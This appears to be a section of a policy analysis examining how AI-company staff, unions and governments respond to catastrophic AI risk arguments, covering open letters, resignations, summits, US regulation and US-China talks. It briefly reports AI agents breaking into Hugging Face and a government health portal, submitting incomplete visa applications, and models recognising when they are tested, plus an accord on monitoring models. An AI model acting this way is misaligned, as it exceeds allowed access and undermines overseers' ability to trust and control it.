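The launch list had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from people at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, as well as recruiters and salespeople. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison, and later rose to 1,386.

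Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whom thezvi quotes, estimated the share of each company's staff who signed by dividing the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Other published staff figures give different shares.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Other staff figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 5,300 (September 2026) | 10.3% |
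| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4,500 (March 2026) | 7.8% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% | Nearly 200,000 (all of Alphabet) | 0.1% |

The figure of 5,300 employees for Anthropic comes from its stock market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Mint's *AI boom?* gives the figure of 4,500 for OpenAI and says the company planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI hired at a steady rate, it had about 6,100 employees in late July, of whom nearly 6 per cent signed. Anthropic's employees would then have been less than twice as likely as OpenAI's to sign, rather than three times as likely. The figure for Google is the least reliable, because some of its signatories work outside DeepMind.

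These percentages don't measure how many employees agree with the letter. Some who didn't sign may have disagreed, and others may have been afraid to sign or never heard of it. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Letters can get signatures from almost all employees when they feel strongly enough. In November 2023 about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. But they were reacting to a crisis at their own company, and many had shares whose value was at risk.

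### Signing with the employer's approval

Anthropic employees needed little courage to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, since their company endorsed it and their chief executive had signed it. OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop tools for doing so. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of a conflict between these companies and their staff. They fit the prediction that employees repeat warnings that help their employer, but employees who sincerely agreed with their employer would have signed too.

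Google and Meta did not immediately endorse the letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not respond in time. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. A comment like that is better evidence of independent belief than a signature from an Anthropic employee, though senior people at Google and Meta also signed.

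Far fewer employees have signed letters that made stronger demands. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current staff at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind who signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. None were company leaders. Nine months later, more than 1,000 people at the same companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Some employees may have changed their minds because AI had become more capable and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the letter also asked for much less and had the support of two employers, and either difference could explain most of the increase.

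A letter about military AI in February 2026 tested employees' independence better. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on military use. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement it had rejected, and employees of both companies asked them to adopt limits like Anthropic's. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed by the first evening it counted, some of them anonymously. The signatories thought the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that this works only "if none of us know where the others stand". They were trying to create common knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety had with its statement on extinction. But the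 letter was about surveillance and weapons, so signing it does not show what they thought about loss of control.

### Contracts and the right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", before companies began endorsing such letters. Six were anonymous, according to The Hill. The employees argued that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked the companies not to forbid criticism about risks. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

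Nearly half of the 2024 signatories withheld their names, compared with 24 per cent of those on the 2026 launch list. Thirteen people are too few for a firm comparison, but criticising an employer carries more risk than signing a letter it supports. A few weeks before "A Right to Warn", journalists had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who would not promise never to disparage it. One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to promise, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo did not know this when he refused, so his refusal was a costly act even though he kept the shares.

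Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They are less useful to someone who thinks her employer is building something dangerous but legal, as the 2024 signatories pointed out. California partly closed this gap with SB 53, which protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not protect a researcher who trains the models.

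### Resignations and shares

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

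Those shares could have been very valuable. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, published by International Business Times Australia, cites media reports that Anthropic could be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion on the stock market, compared with $380 billion in February. Shares granted at the February price would be worth four to five times as much, ignoring any new shares issued since. Employees who leave also give up a high income. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic spends an average of over $100,000 per employee per month on personnel.

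Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay at a company. Once the shares vest, employees can leave and keep them, but then have a financial reason not to damage the company's reputation. Coxon had no such reason to protect Anthropic, as he told Mills, but he criticised OpenAI while still owning shares in it. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably left after their shares had vested.

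Owning shares gives employees little power over the company. Under Anthropic's filing, staff other than the founders receive a class of shares that carries votes on only a narrow set of issues. An employee who wants a slower pace will have to persuade the executives, since she cannot outvote them.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He objected to the race itself and expected it to make companies cut corners. His most useful testimony may be his observation from work that AI models realising they are being tested was now "just a daily fact". This is relevant to deceptive alignment, and such evidence might change laboratory employees' minds before anyone else's. But Coxon didn't say when he began to worry, so it is unclear whether it changed his.

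Some people who resign over "safety" are worried about something other than catastrophe. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports two departures in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would lead the company to manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril", but also that it was hard to ensure the organisation's values guided its actions. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in October and called for laboratories to operate like nuclear plants.

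Coxon and Robinson had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Most of the other signatories presumably kept their jobs, but this does not show that they were insincere. Resigning is only one possible response to believing that AI is dangerous, and some people resign without announcing why. Public resignations are also a biased sample of opinion. An employee who examined the same arguments as Coxon, found them weak and kept working would have had no audience, whereas Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day.

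### Why people stay

In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, Coxon said that many of his colleagues at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He said that those at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. This racing argument gives people who accept the danger a reason to keep building.

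Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate counts against the prediction that employees with valuable shares deny the risk most.

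Another reason for safety researchers to stay is that the most advanced models are inside the companies. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in his comment on the July letter that he had devoted his career to safety because AI could go very well or very badly. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described safety teams sprinting to prevent new risks every few months. If safety researchers left, the companies might keep building the same models with fewer people checking them. This reason applies less to people like Coxon, whose work made the models more capable.

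Staff who stay can also try to change their company's policy. For *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), the Irish Times spoke to a dozen employees of AI companies, six of whom said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Others had formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". This suggests that staff are more concerned in private than the public record shows, but employees who agree to talk to a journalist about their fears are probably more worried than their colleagues.

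Critics think these reasons are too convenient. Coxon called it arrogant to gamble on winning the race from inside a private company, and told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Pay is another obvious motive. A researcher who would stay for the money alone can still sincerely believe that her departure would achieve nothing, and the money may make that belief easier to hold.

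One person's departure would probably achieve little, since a leading company can replace almost anyone, but the same isn't true of hundreds of people leaving together. Altman returned to OpenAI within days of the 2023 letter in which nearly all its employees threatened to leave. Laboratory staff could presumably put similar pressure on their employers over safety if enough of them wanted to. Rival companies and other countries would still be in the race, which is why the July signatories asked a government to help.

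Vesting dates could help separate financial motives from the others. If money keeps worried employees in their jobs, resignations over safety should cluster just after large blocks of shares vest. If they stay because of the race or their safety work, such resignations should follow incidents and new models. The companies have the data to check this, though they may not know each person's real reason for leaving.

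### Union demands

Union federations mostly leave catastrophe out of their demands. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published priorities for AI that included stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work, copyright protection, training and a say for workers in AI research. It did not list loss of control over AI. The omission looks more like a low priority than a rejection of the arguments, because members pay a union to protect their jobs and working conditions.

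Some unions have objected more directly. Before the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, the Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation, helped organise an open letter from more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners. The signatories complained that the summit concentrated on speculation about remote existential risks and shut out the workers and communities that AI already affected. They wanted to be included in the discussions, and their complaint that existential risk was a distraction did not depend on whether the risks were real.

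Creative workers have used strikes to win specific protections against AI without having to take a position on whether it could cause human extinction. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a rule barring studios from requiring writers to use AI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won requirements for consent and payment when studios make digital replicas of performers.

Data workers, who label AI training material and filter out violent or abusive content, have more basic complaints. In May 2024, 97 of them in Kenya wrote to President Biden about low pay and psychological harm, and compared their conditions to modern slavery. Technology workers outside the leading laboratories have also emphasised harms they can already see. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees, who gave their job titles but not their names, warned that their company's rush to build AI would damage democracy,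 jobs and the climate. Researchers in the surveys also worried about jobs, but few of them face the same risk of losing their own as a call-centre worker does.

### Alliances in California

SAG-AFTRA joined forces with AI safety groups over California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm that most leading developers opposed. In September 2024 it urged Newsom to sign the bill, although the bill did not cover digital replicas of actors. That month Newsom signed two replica laws that the union wanted, then vetoed SB 1047. The union's support is evidence that workers' organisations can adopt safety arguments, but the union sacrificed little by giving it. The evidence would be stronger if the union had given up one of its own demands in exchange.

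California's unions and safety groups had different priorities the following year. The state's labour federation sponsored SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Encode AI, a non-profit that later helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, co-sponsored SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7. Politicians can easily grant one group's demands and refuse the other's when the two ask for different laws. An alliance would be harder to divide if it put worker protections and rules on catastrophic risk in the same bill, but that bill would also face the opponents of each.

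The two sets of demands overlap. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed labour markets alongside safety in her comment on the July letter, and called for binding regulation. In 2024, laboratory employees asked for protection when they report danger at work, which unions have long experience of providing to their members. But unions and laboratory employees might disagree about what to do with that protection. A union may accept a powerful new model if the employer promises retraining and no dismissals, whereas someone who fears losing control of the model would still want to stop it.

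### Leaders and members

Union leaders can adopt a position on AI without asking members what they think about catastrophe. Members may also have opposing interests. Electricians and construction workers earn money building data centres, while screenwriters fear the models that run in them. A federation that represents both will find it easier to agree on bargaining rights than on whether AI development should slow down, so its silence about catastrophe may reflect the limits of agreement among its unions more than the beliefs of their leaders or members.

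Many union members could be concerned even if their leaders say nothing. If the AFL-CIO's nearly 15 million members resemble the voters in The Argument's poll, about four million of them think AI is likely to make humanity extinct. Most of those four million probably rank other issues higher, as voters with that view did in the poll, and might still want their union to focus on pay in its next negotiation.

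## Governments

Governments can require every AI company to do what none will do alone, but they disagree about whether they should. All the governments compared here have signed a declaration about AI safety, which required no sacrifice from them. Some have since written binding rules for the most powerful models, while others have tried to prevent such rules. Parts of the same government can also disagree. In September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and by mid-October his director of national intelligence was considering whether to make companies report the harm their systems cause.

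### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first of four international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). In the official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and asked developers to reduce dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Every government with a leading AI company formally endorsed both halves of the AI safety argument by signing.

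The signatories also called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and welcomed policies to help developing countries "address the development gap". These goals gave governments that cared little about catastrophe a reason to sign, and became the themes of later summits.

Fewer governments joined the Bletchley summit's practical agreement than signed its declaration. The day after the declaration, ten countries and the EU agreed with ten AI companies to cooperate on testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The other 18 of the declaration's 29 signatories, including China and India, were not part of this agreement, though Britain, as host, may not have invited all of them.

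France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), the summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. China signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Council of the European Union circulated, but the United States and Britain did not. "Safe" was now one of several adjectives in the statement, alongside "ethical" and "secure".

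The two governments that refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, the United States and Britain, had different complaints. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vance thought governments were too worried about AI, while Britain wanted the statement to say more about one of AI's dangers.

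India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the first of the series in the Global South, and her headline puts the investment pledges it brought at $200 billion. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) opens with a Sanskrit motto meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and the belief that AI's promise depends on sharing its benefits. One of the summit's seven themes was "Safe and Trusted AI", but CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the result as a set of voluntary principles. This time the United States and Britain both signed, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and a government that dislikes regulation has little reason to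 object to voluntary principles about sharing benefits.

The number of signatories rose from 29 at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and about 90 in New Delhi, as the declarations focused less on catastrophe. Britain invited only a small group of countries to Bletchley, so the later hosts could have collected more signatures for the Bletchley text as well. The increase therefore does not show that most of the world was unpersuaded by the safety argument. The totals are also uncertain. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries in Paris and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 endorsements in New Delhi, three more than the first reports.

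### The case for putting development first

India signed the AI summit declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. Its government therefore doesn't reject the safety argument, but its national AI guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint". Governments without frontier developers have three reasons to give catastrophic risk lower priority than development.

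Some governments may have more urgent uses for AI than others. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 10,000 lives a year in India, and a safety rule delays it by two years. The delay would lead to 20,000 deaths. If the rule lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 50,000, it would save an expected 28,000 of India's 1.4 billion people, so it would be worth the delay. If it lowered the chance by one in a million, it would save an expected 1,400, which would not justify the delay. A health minister in Delhi and an AI safety researcher in Berkeley could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about how much any rule reduces the risk. The best rule for both would restrict the training of frontier models without delaying the tool.

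Safety rules could also preserve the lead of the countries that write them. A government whose companies already have advanced models can more easily accept a licensing requirement for such models. India has long refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, because the treaty recognises five countries' nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else's.

But current proposals would burden few developers in poorer countries. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training such a model would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Hardly anybody outside the United States and China has that much computing power to spare. Limits on downloadable models would affect poorer countries more, because developers who can't afford to train a large model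 often adapt somebody else's.

The third complaint is about who makes the decisions. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the seven major international initiatives on governing AI. A government that had no say in a rule has good reason to ask whose interests the rule serves, even if the danger is real.

Advocates of AI safety reply that a catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it. Australia has no frontier developer, but it said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An engineered pandemic would probably do the most damage where hospitals have the least capacity. Poorer countries therefore have a stake in frontier safety but little power over the companies, which gives them a reason to want international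 rules, provided they help write them.

Material interest could also explain India's position, since it was seeking investment from companies that safety rules would restrain. Turning down a large data centre over safety would be good evidence that the government accepts the safety argument even when it loses investment by doing so, but accepting one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because most data centres pose no obvious danger of catastrophe.

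### Safety, security and standards

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Both renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". It has continued to fund AI safety research, so the renaming may not have changed its work much.

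America renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". But he kept the centre's role in evaluating models for national security and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. That wording seemed to exclude loss of control, the risk that most worries AI safety researchers, because it had not yet happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which demonstrated a milder form of it.

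Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official can't choose between them by renaming an institute. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, is guidance rather than law and includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The 2024 version warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to "seize control from humans", which is close to the instrumental convergence argument. But the framework also covers threats to social order, and binding rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese officials can adopt arguments about losing control of AI and use the same vocabulary to justify censorship.

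The European Union has written the strictest binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

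| Text or body | What "safety" mainly covers | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | No |
| Paris statement (2025) | One quality of good AI, beside ethics and inclusion | No |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) | Demonstrable risks to national security | No |
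| EU rules for general-purpose models (2024–25) | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Yes |
| China's framework (2025) | Technical faults, misuse, social order and loss of control | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Trust, as a condition for sharing AI's benefits | No |

The EU's rules are the only ones in the table with penalties for companies that break them. The AI safety and AI ethics communities may find it hard to write papers together, but the EU's AI Act combines their concerns by including harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk.

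### The White House in 2026

Trump began 2026 trying to remove restrictions on AI companies, including those that states had imposed. But in June he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the models' skill at hacking (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). When company heads called for a slower pace in September, he dismissed the danger in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said, "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," and called the whole thing a hoax.

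On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models for dangerous skills and unintended hacking, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check the team, and a committee of independent directors reviews the audits. Large companies check their accounts in a similar way, but under laws that punish false accounts. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no means of enforcement.

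In the accord, the companies promised Trump that they would ensure their models don't hack into systems nobody told them to enter. Such a promise makes sense only if the models might do so, but the accord doesn't show that Trump had come to believe the safety arguments. Early in December the companies agreed with the government to form the teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to hold the first meetings of the board committees by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but not how thorough the auditors are unless somebody publishes the results.

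On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Writers on AI risk had for decades used "superintelligence" to mean a future system far cleverer than people, but the official term now also covers existing AI, such as a chatbot on a government website. Any count of how often American officials mention superintelligence will therefore show a huge rise after September 2026, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

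The agencies under Trump went further than he did. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Two weeks later Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He pointed to Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, and told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His force was considering mandatory incident reports.

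Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and is a vice chair of the force, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. He also warned that they might seek regulatory capture by using safety as an excuse for rules that keep out competitors, but he still wants to punish them when their systems do harm. He and Clayton can take that position without expecting human extinction, because ordinary consumer protection and liability laws already apply to careless companies.

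In November, after the midterm elections, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he would work with Democrats on them. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* adds his condition that rules must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He believed China had no guardrails, although many Chinese chatbots need to pass a government security assessment before companies can offer them to the public.

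### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no law on advanced AI by early December 2026, but it had refused to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considers "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

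Some of the strongest opposition to the White House on AI came from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by more than two to one. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin his career.

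From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers of frontier AI models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies worth hundreds of billions. The reports may matter more than the fines, since they would give the state information that companies might otherwise withhold. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 deals with a present harm by forbidding employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants and staff.

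In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft House bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers objected to the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia says in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). On 23 July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of Fiefia's bill.

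After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also planned to add audits of companies whose AI systems help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to examine AI incidents and advise Congress on them.

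Beliefs about AI explain only part of what members of Congress do about it. Some Democrats wanted a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee chairs lobbied against it because it would take over part of their work. Counting only the special committee's supporters would miss legislators who take AI seriously enough to want their own committees to handle it.

### Washington and Beijing

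American and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 arranging talks about AI while competing over it. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI. Rivals can most easily agree on this part of the safety argument because neither has to admit that its own companies might lose control of a system.

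China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify what would count as an incident or what each side would disclose.

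Such a channel could be useful even to governments that doubt AI will escape human control. Suppose hundreds of an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the American government had attacked them. A message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, provided they believed it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. The American government can't promptly warn China about a break-in it hasn't heard about, so the disputes in Congress and the Super Intelligence Force over mandatory reporting also affect the talks with China.

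Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had larger hopes for the next meeting, in Shenzhen, where he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi both endorsed human control over AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would go beyond a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but admitted they had not defined them.

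By early December, the two governments had a named dialogue, a promised channel and some agreed principles, but they had published no rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days earlier, and China had threatened to retaliate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even September's modest agreement might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

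### What official texts leave out

Comparing documents can show what a government was willing to say in public, when a word appeared or vanished, and who refused to sign, but not what officials believed. Diplomats negotiate a declaration until every signatory can accept it, so its wording reflects the least enthusiastic government as well as the most. The host also has reasons to exaggerate the result. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the resulting declaration a "landmark agreement recognising a shared consensus".

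Governments publish few drafts of their declarations, though these would reveal more than the final texts. The Council of the European Union circulated one revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to its members nine days before the New Delhi declaration was due for adoption. It has the same opening as the final text, so negotiators had evidently settled that part by then. Finding out whether anyone had tried to insert "catastrophic" would require the earlier drafts and the objections to them.

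Two governments can also give different accounts of the same conversation. After the September summit, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which may have been a diplomatic way of declining to use the name. In May, the White House announced that China would buy more than $17 billion of American farm products a year, but Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that China did not confirm it. Claims about AI that only one side reports deserve caution for the same reason. In November, China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control, but the more specific promise about military decisions came from Bessent.

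Governments keep secret what may be the most important evidence. Security agencies don't publish all their tests of what models can do with weapons or computer networks, and outsiders can't observe debates among Chinese leaders. A government might privately fear losing control of AI but say nothing, to avoid causing panic or helping a rival. Another might warn about it publicly but let its military ignore the warning.

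### Rivalry, industry, tradition, advice and incidents

With five explanations and only five cases, a determined analyst can make almost any of the explanations fit. Changes within one government are more informative because much else about the country stays the same.

Geopolitical rivalry explains much of what Trump says about guardrails, but it explains his chip policy less well. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers after Huang lobbied for it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though none had shipped. An administration that cared above all about staying ahead of China would be unlikely to allow these sales. The commercial interests of American companies explain the decision better, and many members of Congress who wanted to win the race with China opposed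 it.

The size of the local AI industry seems to explain only some of the differences in how governments treat safety rules. The White House resists them and the US has the largest industry, while the EU has few leading developers and the strictest law. Disagreements inside Europe also fit this explanation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two of the continent's most promising AI companies. But China has the second-largest AI industry and regulates it heavily, and California has passed a safety law although most of America's leading developers are based there.

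Regulatory tradition better explains the form of a government's rules. The EU requires manufacturers to assess the dangers of many products before selling them, and its AI Act extends this to models. Britain prefers expert bodies and voluntary agreements, and has not passed a law on frontier models. American states often act first when Congress cannot agree. Tradition can't explain sudden reversals, though, such as those that follow a change of president. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety tests with the government, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

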